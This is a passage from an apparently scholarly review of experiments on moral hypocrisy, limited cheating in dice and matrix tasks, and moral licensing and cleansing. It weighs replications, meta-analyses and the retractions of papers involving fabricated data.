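Valdesolo and DeSteno used the task-assignment game in 2007 to test for double standards. Their 76 participants rated how fair it was to take the better task, and they were more lenient when they or a member of their own group had taken it than when a member of the other group had. This was striking because the groups were meaningless. But with only about nineteen people in each of four conditions, the estimate is rough.

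Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the study online with 610 Americans. Participants estimated the number of dots on a screen, learned that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", and discussed this in a chat room before one person assigned an 8-minute picture puzzle and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. The replication did not find the original pattern. As APS describes the results, people who had not given themselves the hard task generally rated the choices as equally fair whether they, their own group or the other group had made them. Favouritism appeared only among those who identified strongly with their group.

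The second experiment, with 606 people, replaced the dot groups with Democrats and Republicans. These participants did rate the other side's task assignments as less fair than their own side's, and the strength of their party loyalty made no significant difference. In the two experiments combined, people again judged their own group more kindly. So the bias towards one's own side recurs with real groups, at least in American politics. The claim that any label will produce it did not hold up, and neither did the finding that people judge themselves more leniently than someone from an arbitrary group.

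Self-leniency also appeared in an experiment with a different design. In the 2025 paper *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, Chinese students rated their own transgressions as about half a point more acceptable than other people's. The difference almost vanished (0.03 points) for students who had to memorize a string such as "f594jn8" at the same time. That would make sense if excusing oneself takes mental effort. But with 50 students per group, the reported difference between the groups was about one and a half standard deviations, which is so large that the study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

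Even a reliable double standard wouldn't always be hypocrisy. Rai and Holyoak (2011) point out that the accusation assumes the two cases are essentially identical. People know why they themselves acted, but can only guess at a stranger's reasons. Marta, who reported a trainee for padding his expenses, may sincerely, though probably wrongly, think that his case was different from hers because he was new and had no unpaid overtime to offset the padding.

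In *Neural and Cognitive Signatures of Guilt Predict Hypocritical Blame* (Yu, Crockett and colleagues, 2022), 62 people in a brain scanner decided whether to earn money by giving a stranger painful electric shocks, and then judged other people who had made the same decisions. Observers regarded those who blamed others for choices they had made themselves as hypocritical, immoral and untrustworthy. But the more hypocritically participants blamed, the more conflicted they had felt about their own choices, and the stronger their brain responses that the researchers associated with guilt. The sample was small and the measure of guilt was indirect, but the results suggest that such people believe in the standard they apply to others, and may be less comfortable with themselves than they appear.

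People can also be harder on themselves than on others. Weiss and Burgmer (2021) call this "hypercrisy" in *Other-serving double standards*. In three studies with 1,019 participants, people judged a close friend's or romantic partner's imagined transgressions more leniently than their own. In one scenario, much like Marta's, an employee who is short of money thinks about reporting a few more hours than she has worked, knowing that the company can't check. The effect was weaker for wrongs within a relationship when people saw one person's gain as the other's loss. Weiss and Burgmer also note that few studies had found the usual self-serving double standard in a neutral condition, without first making people feel powerful, for example. Participants only imagined their misdeeds, so they had nothing to excuse, and people may find it harder to stay strict with themselves after they have actually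 claimed the extra hours.

### Did the participants do anything wrong?

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* objects that participants in the coin experiments may not have done anything wrong. If two people see an expensive bracelet on the ground at the same moment, tossing a coin for it seems natural. But if one of them got there first and saw it alone, she has no duty to share her luck with whoever arrives next. The student choosing the task was likewise first on the scene, and the other student was nowhere in sight. The researchers brought up fairness, by asking about it or by recommending equal chances. On this view, participants who gave themselves low marks may have meant only that they could have been more generous.

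The objection is convincing for the students who openly took the better task. They never agreed to equal chances, and they gave themselves low marks after the researchers had told them what others thought fairest. A version of the experiment in which the researchers stated no standard beforehand and seated people in front of a mirror also gives the objection some support. More participants said that taking the better task was right, or that no way of dividing the tasks was, than said that chance should decide. Batson thinks they bent the standard to suit themselves, but they could equally have been saying what they thought when nobody had prompted them.

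It works badly for the students who tossed the coin and overrode it. In the bracelet story, they are like a finder who says "let's toss for it", loses, and pockets the bracelet anyway. She didn't have to offer the toss, but she cheated by ignoring the result. In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, May (2017) asks why anyone would fiddle with a toss that nobody sees instead of skipping it, and answers that they want to be able to justify themselves in private. Someone who saw nothing wrong with taking the better task would not need that justification.

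The button experiments are a cleaner test because they involve no recommended procedure. If people saw nothing wrong in taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, hiding the stranger's payoff should not change how many do it. It does, though the effect in the pooled data is fairly small. Roughly one person in six, then, held the standard strongly enough to follow it when they could see the consequences, but not when they could avoid seeing them. The objection may well be right about the others.

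### What one afternoon can show

The experiments didn't follow anyone beyond the session, so they can't show whether the gap between self-image and conduct is stable. They do show that having the evidence isn't enough to close the gap at once. The students with labelled coins could see that they had lost the toss and still rated their decision higher than people who hadn't tossed.

These participants rated a decision, however, not themselves. A person can rate one choice 5 out of 9 and still think of herself as very honest, or take it as a first sign that she isn't. Dong and colleagues did ask people how moral they were compared with others, and even those told they were average placed themselves above average. But they asked this before the task, so the answers can't show whether cheating changed how people saw themselves.

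The stakes are also small, a raffle ticket or fifteen minutes of arithmetic, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. People may cheat because so little is at stake, and would behave better if more were. Or they may keep up appearances only because they give up little by doing so. The experiment with electric shocks suggests this, since half the participants dropped the pretence. They behaved worse, but the gap between how they acted and how fair they claimed to be may have been smaller.

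A closer test would have the same people toss a coin for a task every month for a year, then ask them how fair they had been. An honest person should win about six of the twelve tosses. Only one honest person in 4,096 would win all twelve, so a report of twelve wins would be strong evidence of cheating.

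## Experiments in which people can cheat a little

Self-concept maintenance is the theory that people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. To test it, researchers need tasks in which people can lie by different amounts, unlike a private coin toss, where someone who loses can only accept the result or lie about it. They mostly use number puzzles and dice.

### Puzzles and dice

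In the matrix task, people get 20 grids of twelve numbers and four minutes to find the two numbers in each grid that add up to exactly 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. In the original version, half of the grids have no solution, but participants don't know this. They tear out the page of grids, keep it, and hand in only a slip with the number they claim to have solved. A control group hands in the grids too. Since people are assigned to the groups at random, both groups should solve about the same number on average. If one group claims an average of 4.2 and the control group solved 3.1, researchers attribute the extra 1.1 to cheating, but they can't tell who cheated.

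Some of the extra claims may be honest mistakes, because people can miscount or wrongly believe they have found a pair (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019, *The Truth About Lies*).

The die-roll task, which the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced, avoids this problem. People roll a die in private, report the number and receive that many dollars, or a similar sum. The task needs no control group, because a fair die is equally likely to land on each number. Suppose 600 people take part and report the following numbers.

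| Number reported | Expected if everyone is honest | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 100 | 135 |
| 6 | 100 | 155 |

If everyone reported honestly, each count would usually fall between about 82 and 118, so luck could explain the 110 fours but not the 155 sixes. The average report is 4.125, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed a six. People therefore gained an average of 62.5 cents each by lying, a quarter of the $2.50 they could have gained.

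It is harder to say how many of them lied. They reported 100 more fours, fives and sixes than expected, so at least about 100 people must have lied. A common method estimates the number of liars from the reported ones alone. Nobody gains by falsely claiming a one, so the 50 people who reported it were presumably honest, and about 50 others rolled a one but reported another number. If those who rolled a one are typical, half of all people lie when it pays. About 500 people rolled less than a six, which would make 250 liars. So the same reports are compatible with either 100 or 250 liars.

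The 35 extra fives matter most for self-concept maintenance, because the people who falsely claimed a five could have earned another dollar by claiming a six.

### The Ten Commandments

In the first experiment of their 2008 paper, Mazar, Amir and Ariely tested the theory's prediction that moral reminders reduce cheating. Before the matrix task, some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and the rest listed ten books they had read in high school. Two of the 229 participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each matrix they claimed to have solved, so a false claim was worth about nine cents on average.

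People who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 matrices after recalling books and 2.77 after recalling the Commandments, a difference of 1.45 (*d* = 0.48). The control groups, which could not cheat, solved 3.06 and 3.12. The reminder seemed to eliminate cheating, but the two groups that could cheat had only about fifty people each, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.29 to 2.61 matrices.

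Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. The original researchers supplied the materials and approved the protocol. The main analysis used the 4,674 people from the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion rules or had obtained an exception before anyone saw the data. People who could cheat claimed 0.11 more matrices after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.31. The reminder did not clearly reduce cheating in any of the 19 laboratories, and there was no sign that it worked better where participants were more religious. The results were similar when the analysis included all 25 laboratories, or only the ten that followed every rule without exception.

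This removes the best-known evidence that thinking about morality makes people cheat less. Reminders may still work, because there was hardly any cheating for this one to reduce. Without the reminder, people who could cheat claimed to have solved only 0.15 more matrices than people who couldn't, and the interval (−0.03 to 0.34) includes zero.

The original paper reported 1.16 extra matrices, but it compared what one group claimed with what experimenters could verify in the other. When Verschuere and colleagues made the same comparison, their difference rose to 0.56. People who had to hand in their grids had evidently claimed more than the experimenters could confirm, perhaps because they hadn't always circled both numbers. This scoring method may also explain some of the apparent cheating in the original experiment.

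The replication is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the theory. Participants claimed to have solved about three and a half of the twenty matrices, which fits the idea that people limit their cheating, but honest people would have claimed roughly the same number.

Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024), in *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, tested reminders in a setting where people did cheat. They asked 551 online workers to toss a coin 20 times. Each reported head earned the worker a ticket in a $50 lottery, and each tail earned a ticket for the children's charity UNICEF. Some workers first read a line about the moral side of the decision, or had to imagine the hungry children the money could feed. Every group reported significantly more heads than chance would produce, and none of the messages made a detectable difference. The researchers planned the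 sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one. The workers also had little to gain from cheating. In the researchers' example, reporting heads every time raises a person's expected winnings by about five cents, though the workers didn't know the odds.

### How far people stop short

The claim that people limit their cheating rests on much more data than the claim about reminders. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 429 experimental conditions in 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants privately rolled a die or tossed a coin and could lie about the result. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, the same average as in the worked example above.

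The theory of self-concept maintenance predicts that many people will cheat a little, rather than a few cheating as much as possible. Whether experiments show this pattern depends on the task. Gerlach and colleagues pooled 44,050 choices from over 550 experiments and found that some people typically falsely claim the maximum in die-roll experiments, while few or none do in matrix experiments. About the same share of people lie in both, but liars exaggerate considerably more in die-roll experiments.

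Gerlach and colleagues also estimated that 52 percent of people lie in die-roll tasks and 30 percent in coin-flip tasks. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their research-checking blog Data Colada, the behavioral scientists Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argued that such figures mean little. The die-roll estimate comes from a method that looks only at how many people report the lowest outcome. In one study, 60 people each tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for every tail they reported. Nobody reported zero tails, so the method counted all 60 as liars, although only about four people should have thrown zero tails.

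The coin-flip estimate depends heavily on one experiment in which people could lie to win a Lindt chocolate. The analysis counted it 48 times, once for each of its three versions in 16 countries. Counting it once would have raised the share of liars from 30 to 35 percent. In their reply, Gerlach and colleagues corrected the die-roll figure to 50 percent, stood by the difference between the tasks, and pointed out that the share of liars had not been their main measure.

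The average gain from lying is more reliable because it uses everyone's report, but it still depends on whom researchers tested and what they offered. Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field, and substantial publication bias in almost all their measures. Their analysis also overlaps with much of the one by Abeler and colleagues, so the two aren't independent evidence.

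The prediction that larger rewards hardly increase cheating has mixed support. Several of the dice and matrix experiments that Gerlach and colleagues cite found no effect of reward size. But some experiments in which one person can mislead another about which option pays better found more lying when there was more to gain, and reward size did matter in the pooled data. The prediction probably holds best when the lie has no obvious victim, so it would fit Marta, whose expense claims only cost a company money.

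### Why people stop

People might cheat less than they could for at least three reasons. They may want to keep seeing themselves as honest, they may want the experimenter to believe them, or they may dislike saying something false, whatever it implies about their character.

The difference between dice and matrices makes sense if people want the experimenter to believe them. A six is as likely as any other number, but a claim to have solved all twenty grids in four minutes would be ridiculous. Gerlach and colleagues cite experiments by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) that support this explanation. People told more partial lies when the top outcome was rarer, and also when the experimenter couldn't check what they had seen. Self-image alone doesn't easily explain the effect of checking, since people know they are lying either way. But if people tell small lies to avoid looking like liars,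 they have less reason to do so when the experimenter can see the true number.

In one experiment, twelve Franciscan nuns rolled a die for a payment that rose with the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. None reported a four or a five, the two best-paid numbers. The chance of this was less than 1 percent if all twelve were honest, so some may have lied to their own disadvantage. Anxiety about seeming greedy might explain such lies, which a dislike of lying alone would not. However, this is one small group picked from hundreds of experiments, and some of those are bound to produce unlikely results by chance.

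Fear of seeming a liar can't be the whole explanation either. Abeler and colleagues compared the predictions of different motives, ran new experiments to separate them, and concluded that people care about being honest as well as about being seen as honest. But people could care about being honest because they want to protect their self-image or because they dislike lying itself. These two motives are almost impossible to tell apart in a die-roll experiment, because both predict that some people will tell the truth even when nobody could know whether they lied.

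The moral reminders were supposed to help distinguish self-concept maintenance from a plain dislike of lying. Having just thought about morality shouldn't matter to people who dislike every lie equally, but it should make lies harder to ignore for people protecting a self-image. The reminder experiment failed to replicate, so the case for favoring self-concept maintenance is much weaker than it looked in 2008.

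Whether partial cheating involves a gap between self-image and conduct also depends on the motive. A man who rolls a two and claims a five because a six would look suspicious may know that he is being dishonest. The tasks don't measure how honest people think they are, so the results alone can't show that he thinks he is honest.

### The fabricated data

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. In one of their three experiments, customers of a US car insurer who signed at the top seemed to report driving about 10 percent more than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. A firm like Marta's could have tried this on its expense forms at almost no cost.

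The five researchers and two new colleagues reported in 2020 that they could not reproduce the effect. According to Huynh and colleagues, people who signed an honesty oath before a task cheated as much as people who signed it afterwards. The 2020 paper also made the insurance data public, and in August 2021 Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated them. The mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, retracted the 2012 paper a month later. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating anything. He later said that his university, Duke, had investigated and found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data.

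In June 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in four papers that Gino had co-written. One was the same 2012 paper, but the suspicious data came from a different experiment. That year *Psychological Science* retracted *Evil Genius?* (2014), on dishonesty and creativity, and *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity* (2015). The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* retracted the fourth paper, *Why Connect?* (2020). Harvard investigated and concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct, and it revoked her tenure in May 2025. She denies the accusations and has sued Harvard.

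These retractions do not cover the 2008 paper on self-concept maintenance, although two of its three authors also worked on the 2012 paper. The retractions leave no good evidence for the idea of signing first. Other forms of oath may still work, since Huynh and colleagues cite a study in which signing one reduced lying in a dice game. Gino also co-wrote well-known studies of how people forget their own dishonest acts, and those need confirmation from other teams.

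The finding that people take only part of what they could gain by lying does not depend on this work. Many independent teams have found it using dice and coins, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, who introduced the die-roll task, had no part in the retracted papers. The failure of the Ten Commandments reminder is equally secure, since 25 laboratories collected the data and made them public. The claim that people who cheat on matrices rarely cheat as much as they can is less secure, because Gerlach and colleagues cite two papers for it and Ariely co-wrote both.

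## Experiments on what a good deed does to the next choice

The cheating experiments leave out what people did beforehand. According to the theory of moral licensing, refusing the supplier's gift makes it easier for Marta to claim a false taxi fare. If so, good conduct could help maintain the gap between her self-image and her behavior, because each decent act would make a less decent one easier without changing her opinion of herself. Psychologists test this with two consecutive tasks. They ask some people to do, recall or imagine something good and others to do something neutral, then compare how the two groups behave in the second task. In this section, effect sizes are positive when the good deed made people behave worse and negative when it made them behave better.

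### The founding experiments

Research on licensing grew rapidly after Monin and Miller (2001) published *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*. In one experiment, people who first had the chance to reject openly sexist claims were more willing than others to prefer a man for a job associated with men. In another, people who first had the chance to choose a woman or an African American for a job that suited anyone were more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job stereotypically suited to the majority. In a further experiment, people who had shown that they were unprejudiced were more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion, even to listeners who did not know about their earlier behavior.

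In 2009 Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin tried to change people's moral self-image more directly. They told participants that the study was about handwriting and had them copy nine words, then use the words in a short story about themselves. The words were flattering for some people ("caring", "generous"), unflattering for others ("greedy", "disloyal") and neutral for the rest ("book", "keys"). The researchers then asked how much each person would give to charity. In a second version, participants imagined managing a factory that had agreed to run its costly pollution filters 60 percent of the time, and said how often they would actually run them. People who had written flattering stories gave less and said they would run the filters less. The researchers proposed that people keep their moral self-worth near a comfortable level, allowing themselves a lapse when it rises and doing good to restore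 it when it falls.

Each group had only 14 to 17 people. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, calculated the effect of flattering stories compared with neutral ones as *d* = 0.62 for donations and 0.59 for the filters. Both confidence intervals ran from slightly below zero to about 1.3.

### Repeating them

Blanken and colleagues repeated the donation experiment with 105 Dutch students and the filter experiment with 150, then ran both online with 940 Americans. Flattering stories didn't make people less generous or less cooperative in any of the three studies. When they pooled the old and new results, the effect was *d* = 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

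The writing task may partly explain the lack of licensing. In each study, between 44 and 56 percent of participants either wrote about someone else or negated the words, for example by saying that they were not very caring. Such a story can hardly improve the writer's moral self-image. But the Dutch students who did write about their own good traits still showed no licensing.

The hiring experiments have a more mixed record. Many Labs, a project in which many laboratories run the same studies, repeated one of them with more than 3,000 people. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the replication's effect as *d* = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Whether that counts as a successful replication depends on which effect is tested. *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), a reply from the original side, objects that the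 replicators targeted a difference between men and women that the theory had never predicted and that had appeared unexpectedly in 2001. That difference did not reappear, but the predicted overall effect did, at about a sixth of its original size.

In *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered replication with 932 Americans, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in which people first choose a candidate from a disadvantaged group. When the second choice concerned ethnicity, the effect was close to zero (*d* = 0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom they excluded). When it concerned gender, the effect was clearly the opposite of what the theory predicts (*d* = −0.38 to −0.50). Štěpán Bahník, one of the peer reviewers, suggested a reason in the reviews published with Chambers (2024), *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. Twenty years ago, people may have felt that they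 were choosing the outstanding Black or female applicant despite their race or sex, whereas now they may feel that they are doing so because of it. If he is right, the same choice is no longer evidence of the same thing about the person making it.

These replications concern famous experiments, which may not be typical. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, therefore sampled at random from about 110 studies that they could run online. They repeated 25 findings, using two and a half times the original number of participants. In the original studies, 73 percent of these findings showed licensing, 4 percent showed people becoming more moral after a good deed, and 24 percent showed neither. In the repeats, 8 percent (two findings, one of them only marginally significant) showed licensing, 20 percent showed people becoming more moral, and 72 percent showed neither.

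### How many people a test needs

Researchers call the chance that a study will detect a real effect its *power*, and they usually aim for 80 percent. For two equal groups and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

15.7 / *d*²

where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. The first meta-analysis of licensing, which Blanken's team published in 2015, gave an average effect of *d* = 0.31. Detecting that takes about 165 people per group. If the true effect is 0.18, a later estimate, it takes about 485, and if it is the 0.15 that Many Labs found, about 700.

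The 91 studies in the 2015 analysis had 7,397 participants in total, an average of about 81 per study, or 40 per group. A study of that size has a little over one chance in four of detecting an effect of 0.31, and about one in eight of detecting an effect of 0.18. Its result is significant only if the measured effect is 0.44 or more, so the significant studies overstate the effect even if licensing is real.

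Donnelly and colleagues made a similar calculation for the original studies in their sample. The typical study had a 59 percent chance of detecting the effect if each original estimate was exactly right, but only an 11 percent chance if the repeats were closer to the truth. With power that low, it is hard to see how 73 percent of the findings could have shown licensing unless many failures went unpublished or researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that showed the effect.

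### Averaging the studies

At least five meta-analyses have pooled this literature, and their averages differ a good deal. They include many of the same experiments, so they are not independent.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, averaged 106 effects and got *d* = 0.319, almost the same result as the 2015 team. The effect varied with culture, and it was larger when researchers compared a good deed with a bad one instead of a neutral one. The larger effect would be expected if bad deeds have an effect of their own, because the comparison then adds the two effects.

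Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, checked these data and found errors. In the largest, an experiment with an effect of about 0.5 appeared twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. The original paper had labeled its standard errors as standard deviations, and dividing by the smaller number inflated the effect. After Kuper and Bott also merged results from the same participants, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27. Only one study from South-East Asia was left, too few to support a claim about culture there.

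Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias in two ways. First, they estimated how effects shrink as studies become more precise and extrapolated to a perfectly precise study, which gave −0.05. Second, they estimated how much less likely nonsignificant results were to be published and calculated what the average would have been without that filter, which gave 0.18. The first method can overcorrect when researchers choose larger samples because they expect smaller effects. The second can undercorrect if journals also accept results that just miss significance, as some did in this literature. When they allowed for that, the second estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower, though they warn that this analysis was exploratory. Values between 0.06 and 0.16 fit the confidence intervals of both methods.

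Ferguson and colleagues objected that the earlier analysts had included experiments only if the researchers had predicted licensing. This left out experiments with the same design whose researchers expected good deeds to lead to more good deeds. When they added these, the average of 217 effects was *g* = 0.04. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, returned to a narrower set of studies.

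| Analysis | Data | Average effect | What the average conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken's team, 2015 | 91 studies, 7,397 people | 0.31 | Larger in published studies than in unpublished ones |
| Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017 | 106 effects | 0.32 | Varies with culture and type of comparison |
| Kuper and Bott, 2019 | 76 effects from the 2017 data | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 after correction for publication bias |
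| Ferguson and colleagues, 2024 | 217 effects, 31,242 people | 0.04 | 0.25 when the second act was a bad one |
| Rotella and colleagues, 2025 | 155 effects from 115 experiments, 21,770 people | 0.21 | Slightly below zero after correction; depends on who is watching |

The result in the fourth row is hard to reconcile with the theories. Ferguson and colleagues found licensing when the second task offered a chance to do something bad, such as cheating, but not when it offered a chance to do something good, such as giving to charity. On the credentials account, a good record helps people reinterpret doubtful behavior, and keeping one's money is easier to reinterpret than cheating, so licensing should have been stronger for missed chances to do good. Rotella and colleagues rated directly how ambiguous each second act was and found that ambiguity made no detectable difference to licensing. Neither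 test is decisive, because researchers judged the ambiguity and participants may have seen the acts differently.

### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella and colleagues suspected that the experiments got different results because licensing depends on an audience. They argue that a good reputation takes less effort to keep than to earn, so people who have just impressed an observer can do a little less without losing it. They sorted the experiments by who could see the participants' choices.

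| Who could see | Effects | People | Average effect (*g*) | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter, directly | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Other people nearby, not watching directly | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The evidence for licensing depended on whether anyone was watching. When the experimenter could see what people did, the corrected data were about nine times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. When nobody was watching, they were about nine times as probable if there was no effect. An audience should make little difference if licensing works by reassuring people in private, so much of what looked like self-reassurance may have been people managing what others thought of them. In that case, Marta's refusal of the gift would make her freer with her expenses mainly if the same accountant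 knew about both.

This could explain why online replications fail, including those by Xiao and by Donnelly. It doesn't explain why the Dutch students showed no licensing in a laboratory, although they did fill in their questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles.

The figure for watched participants is the weakest part of the case. Each of the 11 effects comes from about 50 people, compared with about 220 when nobody was watching, and publication bias distorts small studies most. Bias is also hard to detect with only 11 results. The interval around the corrected estimate of 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Participants were not randomly assigned to be watched or unwatched across these experiments, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The reputation account also implies that licensing should be stronger when one audience sees both acts. Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments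 that presented the two tasks as unrelated studies, or had different people run them, with experiments that did neither. They found no reliable difference, but their second category also includes experiments in which nobody was really watching.

Rotella and colleagues call the evidence for a private motive inconclusive rather than negative because the studies weren't designed to test private motives. People do not necessarily think about what sort of person they are after a good deed, so if an experiment didn't prompt them to and found no licensing, we can learn little from it about what happens when they do. There was some licensing when participants imagined doing good (0.24) or stated an intention to (0.53, from only five effects), which may have prompted such thoughts. Among unobserved people, licensing was also stronger in person (0.25) than online (0.06). Rotella and colleagues attribute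 this to the social cues of a laboratory, but being alone in a quiet room might also make people reflect on themselves. None of these figures is corrected for publication bias. Results in the unobserved group also varied widely, so an average near zero could combine licensing in some experiments with its opposite in others.

The strongest older evidence for a private motive is Monin and Miller's experiment in which listeners did not know about the speaker's good record. Kuper and Bott list only 21 participants in it. A better test would randomly assign people to do a good deed or a neutral one, with or without an observer. If the corrected estimates are right, about 120 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect the difference an observer makes.

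### When one good deed leads to another

Most people would expect a good deed to make the next one more likely, and sometimes it does. The foot-in-the-door technique involves asking for a small favor and then a larger one. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to promote it. The average across 37 effects from such experiments on helping and giving was *g* = −0.44, a larger effect than any of the overall averages for licensing. These studies are also small, with a median of 74 people, so publication bias may have inflated this figure too.

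It is less clear what decides between the two outcomes. In their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), Mullen and Monin conclude that people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how an act connects with their values, and to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have done. On this view, if Marta thinks "I sent the gift back because I'm honest", she should fill in her form more carefully. If she thinks "I gave up a case of wine this month", she may feel entitled to a taxi. Other researchers have proposed that consistency is more likely when the deed was costly or in the distant past, or when people feel committed to a value, and that licensing is more likely when the deed was free or recent, or when people feel they have made progress.

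One or two experiments support each proposal, but the pooled data offer little support. Ferguson and colleagues coded whether each first task made people focus on their identity or on their behavior, a distinction that should capture much of the difference, and found that it had no significant effect. The story-writing task from 2009 has also given inconsistent results. Sachdeva's team found that it made people less generous, while Blanken's team found no difference. Another team found in 2009 that writing about one's moral traits made people more generous.

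The answer also depends on which studies analysts include. When participants had actually done something good, Ferguson and colleagues found that they behaved somewhat better afterwards (−0.16), while Rotella and colleagues found the opposite (0.26). About half of the real-deed experiments in Ferguson's analysis could be foot-in-the-door studies, which Rotella's left out. Those studies differ from the others because the first deed is always real, the second is always a good one, and the second request is always bigger. Any of these differences could explain why people stay consistent.

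### Making up for a wrong

The evidence for moral cleansing is slightly stronger than the evidence for licensing. In a second meta-analysis, Ferguson and colleagues pooled 132 effects from 14,443 people who had done, recalled or imagined something bad. These people were afterwards more likely than others to do something good (*g* = 0.27, interval 0.18 to 0.37). The analysis found no reliable evidence that bad behavior led to more bad behavior.

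There was also no reliable sign that guilt led people to refrain from bad behavior. If this pattern holds, people who feel guilty tend to do good somewhere else and do not necessarily stop what they feel guilty about. After a month of padding her claims, Marta might restore her moral self-image by giving generously to a colleague's leaving present, and then go on padding the claims.

The evidence for cleansing from single experiments is mixed. In the online study by Blanken and colleagues, people who had written about themselves with negative words gave more to charity than the other groups, but they did not run the factory's filters more. The two Dutch studies found no cleansing, and pooling all the results with the original ones gave an effect of *d* = 0.04. But many participants avoided writing badly about themselves, so the task may not have made them feel they had done anything wrong.

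### Lowering people's opinion of themselves

In most of these experiments, researchers assumed that a good deed raised moral self-image and a guilty memory lowered it, but they didn't measure it. Keller and Szakál (2025), in *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior*, did measure it, in an online experiment with 2,194 students at the University of Szeged in Hungary. Four-fifths of the students, but not the rest, first answered four questions about common kinds of dishonesty, such as cheating for better grades, and placed their own conduct on a scale from unethical to ethical. All the students then rated their own honesty from 0 to 10, which was the measure of self-image, before rolling a virtual die ten times and reporting the total. The higher the total they reported, the better their chance of winning a voucher worth about $10.

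| | Self-rated honesty (0–10) | Reported total of ten rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting, on average | | 35 |
| Not reminded of past dishonesty | 8.40 | 37.14 |
| Reminded | 7.84 | 36.38 |

After adjusting for age, gender, grades and course of study, Keller and Szakál estimated that the reminder lowered self-rated honesty by 0.50 points and the reported total by 0.78. The drop in the total amounts to roughly a third of the cheating but is only just significant (*p* = 0.046). Twenty-five students claimed ten sixes in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 60 million attempts.

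Keller and Szakál conclude that a lower moral self-image caused the students to cheat less. They estimate that each extra point of self-rated honesty adds about 1.55 to the reported total, essentially by dividing the reminder's effect on the total by its effect on self-rated honesty. This estimate is valid only if the reminder affected cheating through self-image alone. The questions could also have made students think about dishonesty just before they had a chance to cheat, or hinted at what the study was about. The Ten Commandments reminder had no clear effect, but it didn't ask people about their own wrongdoing, so it can't rule out that the questions worked by making students think about dishonesty.

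The result fits the moral credits theory, which predicts that people with a bad record will make amends, better than the simple self-signalling model, which predicts that evidence of past selfishness will make people behave worse. It supports licensing only by extrapolation, because the experiment did not boost anyone's self-image. The effect appeared in an anonymous online task, where the reputation account predicts little effect, although students may have suspected that the software recorded their rolls. Even the reminded students rated their honesty at almost 8 out of 10, and as a group they still reported more than they had rolled.

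## Experiments on memory and judgment after the act

The Hungarian students thought a little less of themselves after answering questions about their own past dishonesty. People seldom face such questions outside experiments, so their opinion of themselves depends on what they remember and whether they see anything wrong with it. Marta might forget the taxi claim, or remember it as smaller than it was. She might also remember it exactly but not notice that it conflicts with her report on the trainee.

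### Whether people forget their own wrongs

Kouchaki and Gino (2016), in *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, argued that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear and vivid, and that this explains why they repeatedly behave dishonestly. They reported nine studies with more than 2,100 participants. Journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers, including one in Psychological Science that Kouchaki co-wrote, so it matters who collected these data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data in their joint papers, Kouchaki says that Gino had no part in collecting the data for six of the nine studies. Gino did take part in the other three, and Kouchaki says she never had the raw data for those and lacks what she would need to reproduce their results. The journal does not appear to have retracted the paper.

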